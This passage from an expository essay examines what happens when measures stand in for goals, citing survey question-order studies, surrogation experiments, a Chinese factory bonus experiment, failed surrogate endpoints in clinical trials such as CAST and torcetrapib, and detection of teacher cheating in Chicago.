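When the question about life came first, the number of dates students reported was almost unrelated to how happy they said they were (a correlation of −0.12). When it came second, the correlation was 0.66, which means the two answers had about 44% of their variation in common. Each group in the dating experiment had 60 students, so the 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.36 to 0.14 for the first correlation and 0.49 to 0.78 for the second. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

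The average happiness rating did not change significantly. Asking about dating first seems to have raised the ratings of students who went on many dates and lowered the ratings of those who went on few, and these changes roughly cancelled out. A researcher who compared only the averages would have concluded that question order made no difference.

A later retelling quoted by Econlib gives the lower correlation as −0.012. The 1987 report gives −0.12, which fits its significance tests much better. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, so the conclusion is the same. The retelling also has the students counting their dates in the previous month, as does Kahneman's, but the question in the 1987 report was about a normal month.

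Kahneman sees the study as a case of attribute substitution. Thinking about dating leaves a student with a good or bad feeling about that part of life, and he then uses the feeling to answer the much harder question about his life as a whole. The correlations were lower when the linking introduction told students that the researchers wanted to learn about two areas of life that might matter for well-being, and then listed dating and life in general. Strack and colleagues explain this by the rules of ordinary conversation. If someone asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?", the second question is probably about the children. A student who had just reported on his dating may have thought that the researchers wanted to hear about everything else.

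If so, the introduction may have overcorrected the mistake by leading students to leave dating out when they judged their happiness. Strack and colleagues found something similar when they asked 40 students in Mannheim how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The answers correlated at 0.91 without an introduction, but only at 0.59 when an introduction presented happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being. Putting a measure next to the aim might stop people from confusing the two, but it might also make people exaggerate the difference.

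The evidence from other surveys is mixed. Strack and colleagues describe one in which married people rated their general happiness higher after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances. In another, 52% of married people called themselves very happy when the general question came first, but only 38% did when it followed a question about their marriage, even though well over 60% called their marriage very happy. Strack and colleagues also cite a 1985 review of survey results, which found that order effects are less common than one might expect. However, Kahneman reports that a 1991 experiment by Schwarz, Strack and Mai used the order of questions to make people judge their well-being by their marriage.

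Schwarz and Strack (1999) go further, arguing that trivial events, such as finding a dime or the result of a football match, can profoundly affect how satisfied people say they are with their whole lives. They add that when people are asked the same question twice within an hour, their answers have a correlation of no more than 0.60. Part of this case now looks weaker. Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* (2019), a critical post on a psychology research blog, reports that a major attempt failed to reproduce the key finding of a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore, that people judge their lives by their current mood. The 1983 study is separate from the dating study, and a question about dating is more relevant to a student's happiness than a passing mood is, but the failed replication is still a reason not to treat 0.66 as typical of the effect of a preceding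 question.

### Managers who take the score for the strategy

Companies often pursue a goal that is hard to measure, such as customer loyalty, and track it with a measure such as a survey score. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave the name *surrogation* to the mistake of acting as though the score were the loyalty itself. They predicted it from attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Instead of asking "Will this make customers more loyal?", a manager may ask "Will this raise the score?", which is easier to answer and has probably just been on the manager's mind.

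They also predicted that surrogation would be most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less common when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. At the mine, a builder whose pay depends on descent time alone would be more likely to think of speed as quality than one whose pay also depends on how many sleds come back for repair.

The result alone doesn't show how several measures affect people's thinking. They might help because no single number comes to mind as the answer, so the manager has to think about what they all stand for. But several measures also cover more of the strategy than one does, so a manager who cares only about his bonus will do less damage by pursuing them. Only the first explanation involves surrogation. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at what people do when the measure no longer affects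 their pay.

A later experimental paper, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. This is stronger evidence that people mistake the measure for the aim, since the managers gained no money by pursuing the measure. The paper notes that earlier research found more surrogation when pay did depend on a measure. The experiments also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart.

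An employer therefore can't expect to solve the problem just by abolishing the bonus. This fits Nguyen's couple with the Fitbits, whose steps earned them nothing. It also partly answers the proposal that people treat a measure only as evidence about the aim. They can do so, but it takes effort every time they use the number, and someone who looks at it every day probably won't always make that effort.

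Two remedies besides using several measures have some experimental support. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers surrogated less when they helped select the strategy. This may be because arguing about whether to pursue loyalty or low prices requires managers to think about loyalty apart from any score. Bentley found that surrogation fell when a written explanation accompanied the numbers. An explanation restores some of the context that Porter argued numbers leave out.

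Both remedies have drawbacks. A company with 50,000 employees can't let them all choose the strategy, and the employees who had no part in choosing it are usually the ones who work to the score. Written explanations take time to read and are hard to compare. Letting people choose for themselves doesn't always work, as Nguyen's humanities campaign showed. Its members still remembered the aims they left out, so involvement may preserve people's understanding of the aim without keeping their actions in line with it.

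Laboratory experiments are well suited to showing that surrogation occurs. Researchers write the strategy and pick the measure, so they know how the two differ. They can also give the measure to some people at random and not others, which a company would rarely do. In a company, a manager who focuses on a survey score might be surrogating, obeying orders, or acting on good private evidence that the score predicts sales.

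It is harder to tell how much surrogation to expect at work, because experiments of this type tend to use short tasks, student participants and invented firms. A student who has read a few sentences about an imaginary company's strategy knows little about its customers apart from the score, so relying heavily on the score may be sensible. A manager who has dealt with real customers for twenty years has other ways to notice that something is wrong, and probably cares more about it. But she has also seen the score every month for all that time, and her colleagues talk about it constantly. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the problem, and using more experienced participants would not settle the matter unless they also worked with the measure for longer.

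### Secret inspections in five Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided some of these problems by studying 126 workers doing their ordinary jobs. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The workers packed clocks and alarm devices or assembled simple parts, and did not know they were in an experiment.

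The factories recorded how much each worker produced but paid little attention to quality in these jobs. They inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made those. The researchers hired inspectors to check every product secretly, either in a separate room or after the workers had gone home. This let the researchers measure quality, which mattered to the factories, while the workers had every reason to believe that nobody was measuring it.

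Each session usually lasted three days. On the first day, the researchers only observed. On the second, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit they produced above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than their usual output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day, the two halves swapped conditions, so that fatigue or practice would not favour either one.

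Workers produced 16.2% more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone, but they also made more mistakes. The researchers defined the defect rate as the share of possible mistakes that a worker made, because one product could go wrong in several ways. This rate averaged 0.9% on the first day, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus.

Hong and colleagues report that the bonus increased the defect rate by 72.4%, although the rate rose only from 1.2% to 1.6%. The 72.4% comes from a regression that compares each worker with himself or herself and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to 1% counts for about seventeen times as much as going from 1% to 2%. The regression could produce a figure of 72% if only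 about 6% of the hours changed from no defects to a rate of 1%.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Hong and colleagues report that using the defect rate itself gives the same qualitative results, and that the result does not depend on how small a number they add. In the simple averages, the bonus increased defects by about a third compared with the letter (p = 0.06), which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

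The factories still got more good products. Suppose a worker makes 100 products an hour without the bonus and each can go wrong in five ways, as in the job at the alarm factory. If every mistake spoils a different product, 6% of the products are faulty without the bonus and 8% with it, so the worker makes 94 good products an hour without the bonus and about 107 with it. Hong and colleagues also find that output net of defects rose under every specification they tried. The unmeasured feature got worse, as the multitask model predicts, but this was not a case like sled C.

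That calculation treats a faulty alarm as one alarm fewer. If the alarm fails during a burglary, or the factory loses a customer over it, the extra defects could cost more than the extra output is worth. The bonuses also came to about 40% of base pay, so a 16% rise in output would have increased the wage cost of each product by at least a fifth. The experiment did not test whether the bonus was profitable.

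The effect differed greatly between factories. Three of them paid a fixed hourly wage and two paid mostly by the piece.

| Usual pay | Change in output with the bonus | Change in defect rate (logarithmic estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | Not statistically significant |

The changes are relative to the encouraging letter. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on fixed wages. The researchers suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing almost as much as they could, so the bonus could do little to raise their output. Bartel (2017), in *Multitasking at work*, takes the difference between the two groups as a warning against generalising from one employer's experience with an incentive.

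Piece rates may still harm quality. In the researchers' own model, a higher piece rate makes workers put less effort into quality, so quality may have fallen among workers on piece rates long before the experiment began, leaving little for the bonus to reduce further. The experiment can't test this, because the factories chose their own pay systems and the workers in them did different jobs.

The encouraging letter gave workers no reason to favour quantity over quality, yet they produced 9.4% more per hour than on the first day. The regression showed no increase in defects from the letter, though the simple average defect rate rose significantly, from 0.9% to 1.2%. If the regression is right, employers can get some extra output without making people neglect what nobody measures. But everyone worked the first day without a letter and both later days with one, so practice might explain part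 of the gain. The researchers doubt this because the workers already knew their jobs. They also found almost no gain from the letter among workers on piece rates, who presumably had the same chance to practise.

We can't tell from these results whether the workers surrogated. Hong and colleagues believe that the workers knew quality was important and spent less effort on it to earn the bonus. But workers who had come to think that a good day's work simply meant making a lot of clocks would have produced the same figures. Unlike the surrogation experiments, the factory experiment examines what people do for money, not what they think a measure stands for. An employer who sees only the defects can't tell which remedy to try, since reminding workers that quality matters won't help if they already know it.

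Other field studies have often found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because workers in those studies knew somebody could check their quality. Hossain and List had earlier tested a bonus for quantity in one of the same factories, on jobs where managers could observe quality, and the bonus did not reduce it. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were no worse. Their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

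## Clinical trials in which the measured result improved and patients did not

Clinical trials can test whether a measurable result is a good substitute for the outcome people care about. Patients aren't paid for good test results, so if a drug improves the results but patients die sooner, gaming by the patients can't explain it. Random assignment also makes the groups similar in everything except the treatment, and researchers can record both the test results and the deaths.

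Many trials are too small or too short to show much about deaths, so they rely on test results instead. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, quote the drug regulator Robert Temple's definition of a *surrogate endpoint* as a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use in place of a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions or survives". For example, blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks, and tumour size is a surrogate for survival.

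### Why researchers accept a substitute

Suppose 3% of patients die within a year without a drug and 2% die with it (these numbers are invented). A one-year trial would need about 3,800 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug also lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15, about 140 patients per group would be enough to detect that change, and the answer might arrive within weeks. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that many factors besides treatment affect how patients feel or how long they live, which makes the treatment's effect harder to see. Large final-stage trials are also expensive. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* cites estimates of up to $21.4 million for the median cost.

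Waiting has a cost for patients too, because people who would benefit from a good drug go without it until the trial ends.

Fleming and DeMets describe a trial, then under way, of whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Detecting an effect on symptoms or deaths could have required more than 50,000 men. The researchers instead looked for cancer in biopsies after seven years, which cut the number of men needed to about a third. But about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3% will die of the disease. The drug could therefore reduce the number of cancers found in the biopsies without preventing any deaths.

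### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart problems. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe cases. Nobody had tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs.

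The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to find out. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the design:

1. The researchers recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and felt few or no symptoms from them.
2. They tried the drugs on each patient and checked the results with a portable heart monitor. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients, or 75%.
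3. They randomly assigned those 1,727 patients, and nobody else, to continue on a drug or to take a placebo.

This design favored the drugs because it excluded patients whose beats they had failed to suppress. If suppressing the beats saved lives, it should have done so in the patients who remained. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
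|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 patients. The researchers stopped this part of the trial, and the final count was 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo. One year after joining, 95% of the placebo group and 90% of the drug group were still alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The researchers continued to test moricizine in a second trial, but ended it in 1992 because more patients were dying on the drug.

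A doctor would have found this very hard to discover in his own practice. Among twenty such patients, all of whom had already had heart attacks, he could expect 1.5 deaths in ten months instead of 0.6. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review, reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply were about as common with the drugs as without them, but more often fatal. So a doctor who watched for milder trouble would have had little warning, and the patients' heart monitors would have seemed to show that the treatment was working.

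Doctors may have overreacted to CAST. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, most CAST patients had joined soon after a heart attack, and few had received modern treatment to restore blood flow. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease, for which, according to the review, there was no relevant evidence. Applying CAST's results to different patients was also a guess, though a more cautious one than assuming that fewer extra heartbeats meant fewer deaths.

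### A drug that improved both kinds of cholesterol

CAST might have been a special case, since a drug that acts on the heart's rhythm can easily disturb it. Torcetrapib sounded safer because it raised HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk of heart disease, and lowered LDL cholesterol, which is associated with a higher risk.

The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) summarises the main trial, which enrolled 15,067 people at high risk. Everyone took atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib. The researchers planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days.

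| | With torcetrapib | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL after a year (mg/dl) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL after a year (mg/dl) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in systolic blood pressure | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Major heart problem or stroke | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Death from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Both cholesterol measures improved, but the rate of death was 58% higher with torcetrapib, and the cause remained unknown. Blood pressure rose more with the drug, which might explain the deaths, but in a retrospective analysis, patients whose blood pressure had risen by more than 2.5 points had died less often than the others (0.9% against 1.5%). This doesn't rule out blood pressure, because patients were not randomly assigned to have a large or a small rise. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that affects salt and blood pressure, and the investigators considered that blocking the drug's target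 might itself be harmful.

Using more than one measure helped the managers in Choi and colleagues' experiments, but here it would only have made people more confident in the drug.

### Why correlation isn't enough

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". The extra heartbeats in CAST did predict death, and an invented example shows how a drug can suppress such a predictor and still kill people. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and patients whose extra beats stop have a risk of death 6 percentage points lower than patients whose beats continue. The drug stops the beats in far more patients than the placebo does, but in some other way it also adds 6 points to the risk of everyone who takes it.

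| | Beats stop | Beats continue | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 90 patients, 10% die | 10 patients, 16% die | 10.6% die |
| Placebo | 20 patients, 4% die | 80 patients, 10% die | 8.8% die |

In both groups, patients whose abnormal beats stop are less likely to die. This is also true of the two groups combined, where the death rate is 8.9% among patients whose abnormal beats stop and 10.7% among the rest. Checking the correlation between abnormal beats and deaths would therefore not reveal that the drug is harmful. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

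Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter requirement. A measure is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatments affect the measure is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome. In practice, this mainly requires that

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Here λ is the rate at which patients die (or reach another true outcome) at time t, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. The equation means that once a patient's surrogate history is known, knowing the treatment gives no further information about the risk of death. The surrogate must also help predict that risk. If both conditions hold, a treatment can affect deaths only if it affects the surrogate, and a treatment that affects the surrogate will affect deaths unless its good and bad effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly.

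The invented drug fails this test because patients whose abnormal heartbeats stop have a 10% risk of death with the drug and a 4% risk with the placebo. If the drug affected the risk of death only by stopping these heartbeats, the risk would be 4% in patients whose abnormal heartbeats stop and 10% in the others, with or without the drug. The overall risk would then be 4.6% with the drug and 8.8% without it, and judging the drug by its effect on heartbeats would have given the right answer.

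Prentice uses trials of breast cancer screening to show how demanding his criterion is. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, and possibly no definition meets both.

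Whether a surrogate meets the criterion also depends on which treatments researchers compare. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. The number of cigarettes people smoke could be a reasonable way to judge an educational programme against lung cancer, but it would not show whether a pill meant to prevent the disease works.

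Checking the equation requires data on deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. And *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that later statisticians found Prentice's test doesn't justify causal claims. A patient whose extra beats stop on a placebo may be healthier to begin with than one who needed a drug to stop them, so comparing the two isn't like comparing randomly assigned groups.

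Another approach is to collect many trials and check whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve survival most. Surrogates do worse on this test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a 2022 article on cancer trials, says they are usually acceptable for predicting how individual patients will do, but more rarely for predicting a treatment's effect. One reason it gives is that doctors change a patient's treatment when the surrogate looks bad.

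### The routes from treatment to outcome

Fleming and DeMets explain these failures by drawing the causal paths between a treatment, a disease, a surrogate and the outcome. In the best case, both the disease and the treatment affect patients only through the surrogate. They describe several ways this condition can fail.

When a surrogate is only a by-product of the disease, changing it does nothing for the patient, just as scrubbing the yellow stains off a smoker's fingers won't protect his lungs. Manheim and Garrabrant called this a causal Goodhart effect.

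When a disease causes harm in several ways and the treatment blocks only one of them, the surrogate will make the treatment look better than it is.

**The treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate.** This can make people discard a good drug. In children with chronic granulomatous disease, certain immune cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected interferon gamma to help these cells kill bacteria and at first planned a trial too short to assess anything else. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to count serious infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria.

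**The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease.** Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%.

Doctors measure bone density because denser bones usually break less often. In a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis, four years of treatment increased the density of the women's lower spines by 35%. But the women taking fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, and 72 other fractures, compared with 24. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle, a change revealed only by counting fractures.

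Patients may also value an improvement in the measured result itself. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, let people exercise more, which matters to someone who gets breathless on the stairs. It also raised the death rate in one trial from 23% to 29%. Some patients might accept that trade-off, but they couldn't consider it until researchers had compared death rates.

Fleming and DeMets admit that they can only speculate about which explanation applies in each case, since nobody fully understands the diseases or the drugs. They chose most of their examples because the surrogate had failed, so the examples show that large failures occur in many areas of medicine, but not what share of surrogates fail.

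### Surrogates that have worked

Blood pressure has the best record as a substitute measure. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that lowering it does a patient no immediate good, but that trials had amply shown that it reduced heart attacks and strokes. Companies therefore only had to show that a new drug lowered blood pressure. In one of the early trials Fleming and DeMets cite, there were 17% fewer deaths among people with mildly raised blood pressure who followed a treatment programme that started with diuretics, which make the body lose salt and water.

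Fleming and DeMets still objected to accepting new kinds of drugs on this basis. By 1996, two newer classes made up nearly half of treatment for high blood pressure and cost up to 30 times as much as diuretics. No completed trial had tested whether either class prevented heart attacks or deaths in people whose only problem was high blood pressure. This lack of evidence did not mean that the drugs were ineffective.

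Lowering cholesterol has not reliably helped patients. In a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths by 30%. But the 50 earlier trials had found no overall benefit, and torcetrapib later lowered LDL and increased deaths. Knowing only that a drug lowered cholesterol was not enough to predict which of these results would follow, which fits Prentice's point that a surrogate's validity depends on the treatment.

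Many early HIV trials used a poor surrogate, the count of CD4 cells, which are the white blood cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets compared the effect of treatment on CD4 counts with its effect on progression to AIDS or death in 16 major trials. The counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where the treatment helped, but also in six of the eight where it didn't. At these rates, if half of all treatments work, a significant improvement in CD4 count would raise the chance that a particular treatment works only from 50% to 54%.

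The Concorde trial gave the drug zidovudine to 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, either immediately or when symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher for three years. But 175 people in the immediate group became seriously ill or died, compared with 171 in the other group, and 95 people in the immediate group died, compared with 76 in the other.

Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is a more direct measure because the virus causes the damage. Fleming and DeMets were cautious about it in 1996 because new drugs were lowering it greatly but only briefly. Later drug combinations could keep it low for years. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (2022) lists viral load, along with blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and tumour response, among the surrogates that regulators in the United States and Europe have used to approve drugs. Being on that list does not prove that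 a surrogate is valid, and tumour response is on it despite a poor record.

Fleming and DeMets report an analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced bowel cancer. Adding leucovorin to the usual chemotherapy doubled the share of patients whose tumours shrank by half or more, from 11% to 23%, but made almost no difference to survival. They suggest that few tumours disappeared completely, that the shrinkage often didn't last and that the treatment was toxic. The FDA later approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours, but withdrew that approval after further trials did not show that patients lived longer.

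### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

The trials above counted deaths, infections or broken bones, so both sides could agree on what had happened. In Alzheimer's disease, the aim itself is hard to measure. For more than thirty years, the leading theory has been that a protein, amyloid-beta, builds up in the brain and causes the decline in memory and thinking, so companies developed antibodies to remove it. Several, including bapineuzumab and solanezumab, failed in trials. The FDA approved another, aducanumab, in 2021 based on a surrogate and was heavily criticized for it. The drug is no longer in use. Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, remove amyloid and slowed decline in their main trials.

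*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, April 2026), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It concluded that removing amyloid doesn't seem to produce clinically meaningful effects. HealthDay's *Amyloid-Beta-Targeted MAbs Have Little Impact in MCI, Mild Alzheimer Disease Dementia* (2026) reports the effects as standardised differences, which are the differences between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The last column below converts them into the chance that a random patient on the drug is doing better than a random patient without it, assuming that scores are normally distributed. For a drug with no effect, the chance would be 50%.

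| What the scale rates | Difference in favour of the drugs | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and thinking | 0.11 | 53% |
| Severity of dementia | 0.12 | 53% |
| Everyday activities | 0.09 | 53% |
| More complex activities (two scales) | 0.21 and 0.23 | 56% |

The main objection to the Cochrane review of Alzheimer's drugs is that it mixed ineffective antibodies with effective ones. Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026) quotes this objection from Eisai, which makes lecanemab. Fox News' *Alzheimer’s drugs slammed as ‘ineffective’ in major review, but critics push back* reports that the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, asked Cochrane to withdraw the review.

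Eisai's objection is a good one for deciding whether a patient should take lecanemab, because an average over nine drugs doesn't show how well one of them works, and the average for the approved drugs could well be higher. The objection is less convincing on whether amyloid is a valid surrogate, because the failed drugs are part of that evidence. But the average doesn't settle that question either. If the older antibodies removed less amyloid, their failure would fit the theory that removing more of it helps more. A better test is whether drugs that remove more amyloid slow the decline more. Edo Richard, the review's senior researcher, says there is no such correlation.

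Eisai also points to data from patients who have taken lecanemab for up to four years. A small difference at 18 months could grow, which would matter a lot in a disease that lasts for years. But such long-term data usually lack a randomly assigned comparison group, so it is hard to know how these patients would have done without the drug. The drugs also require regular infusions and brain scans, and they increase the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain, which often cause no clear symptoms. Medical Brief reported in April 2026 that NICE, which advises Britain's health service on what to pay for, was reconsidering both approved drugs after their makers won appeals.

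Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they could still disagree about whether the benefit is worth having. 康 (2026), in *抗阿茲海默症藥物療效定義引論戰 醫療界籲以病患為中心*, a Taiwanese news report from October, describes the neuroscientist Adrian Owen's view that researchers have never agreed on how large an effect has to be to matter, or on which scale. They can therefore call a benefit "modest" without explaining what it would mean for anyone. Amyloid is a surrogate for a score on the dementia scale, which may itself be a rather poor guide to a patient's life. An average difference of 0.12 could also mean a tiny benefit for everyone or a large one for a few people.

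A treatment can help patients without their noticing, because they never experience the faster decline they would have had without it, just as nobody notices the stroke that blood pressure tablets prevented. Trials of blood pressure drugs measured that benefit by counting strokes. Owen wants to know whether treatment gives people more time in which they can live independently, recognise their relatives and do things they care about. Of these, researchers could at least count the months of independent living in both groups.

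## Observational studies of targets in schools, hospitals and research

Governments seldom assign targets at random. They usually set a target for every school or hospital at once, often together with other reforms, and rely on the schools and hospitals to report their own results. Teachers and managers may lose their jobs over these results, and they often handle the data themselves. Researchers have therefore had to look for signs of tampering, find a second source for the same figures, or compare places with and without the target.

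### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Chicago's public schools tested children in reading and mathematics with the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. Until 1996, teachers and parents mostly used the scores to see how well a child was learning. The district then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It threatened to close schools that didn't improve and to dismiss or reassign their staff. It also began to hold back pupils in three grades if their scores were too low.

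In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on the test, for example by changing pupils' answers. They used every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 to search for classes that showed two signs of cheating at once.

The first sign is a jump in scores that disappears the next year, because pupils can't keep a gain they never made. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes from 0 to 1 by how much their pupils' scores rose, and calculated

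SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. If an excellent teacher produces the same jump and the class ranks 0.60 the next year, it gets 1.06. A class that ranks in the middle both years gets 0.50.

The second sign is a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers for half the class. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of this:

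- how unlikely the most surprising block of identical answers is
- how similar the pupils' answers are overall
- whether the similarity is concentrated in a few questions
- whether pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Strange answers and temporary jumps in scores can each occur by chance, and in most classes the two are only weakly related. Temporary jumps suddenly become much more common only among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt calculated how many jumps they would expect in those classes if the weak relationship held there too, and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on where they set the cut-offs.

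This estimate is probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to test their method, it flagged only 4% of classes in which they had corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the pupils. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it flagged fewer than 60%. They also left out teachers who seemed to have filled in answers that pupils had left blank, though this looked common.

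Cheating rose with the stakes, but only in classes with low scores. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.65 percentage points, and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.43. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its regression results imply this order.) These are large increases, because the average rate was only 1.1% on the strict definition used here. The district didn't close any elementary school on probation in these years.

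### Testing the same classes again

In 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a second test, a few weeks after the first. They had to choose using only that year's gains and answers, because the next year's scores didn't exist yet. Central office staff gave a different version of the exam and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results for 117 classes. The figures below are for reading, except those for the random group, which combine reading and mathematics. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

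| Classes | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The pupils knew the retest didn't count, so they may not have tried as hard. But the classes with large gains and normal answers had the same reason to slack off, and their reading scores didn't fall. Cheating is therefore the best explanation for the drop in the first two groups.

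The classes in the second group appeared slightly better than average, but their pupils had actually gained about half as much as pupils in a typical class. An official who looks only at the scores can miss this problem because the apparent gains were too small to prompt an investigation.

Cheating doesn't explain most of the improvement in Chicago's scores, however. According to The Chicago Reporter, the same two researchers had earlier estimated that cheating occurred in about 2% of classrooms between 1993 and 1999 and accounted for no more than 10% of the gains over that period. Even if there was twice as much cheating as they estimated, it would not explain most of the gains.

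The gain probably came partly from learning and partly from practice for this particular exam. The retest can't separate the two, because it was another version of the same exam. A better check is to give pupils a different test of the same skills, on which nobody's job depends. Jacob and Levitt say such studies have found that much of the gain under high-stakes testing doesn't carry over to the other test.

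Suppose scores rise by 10 points on the test that counts and by 3 on the other (these numbers are invented). The 7-point difference may still reflect real learning, because the second test may cover topics the teachers had good reasons to leave out, or the pupils may not have tried hard on it. But a parent or employer who wanted children to be good at arithmetic in general would be disappointed, even if no teacher had altered an answer sheet.

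Schools have found other ways to raise their scores. Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that schools placed more pupils in special education and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the tests. Schools also tried to get pupils to eat more calories on test days. But Jacob and Levitt also cite several studies suggesting that holding schools accountable for scores may raise achievement.

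### Waiting times in the English health service

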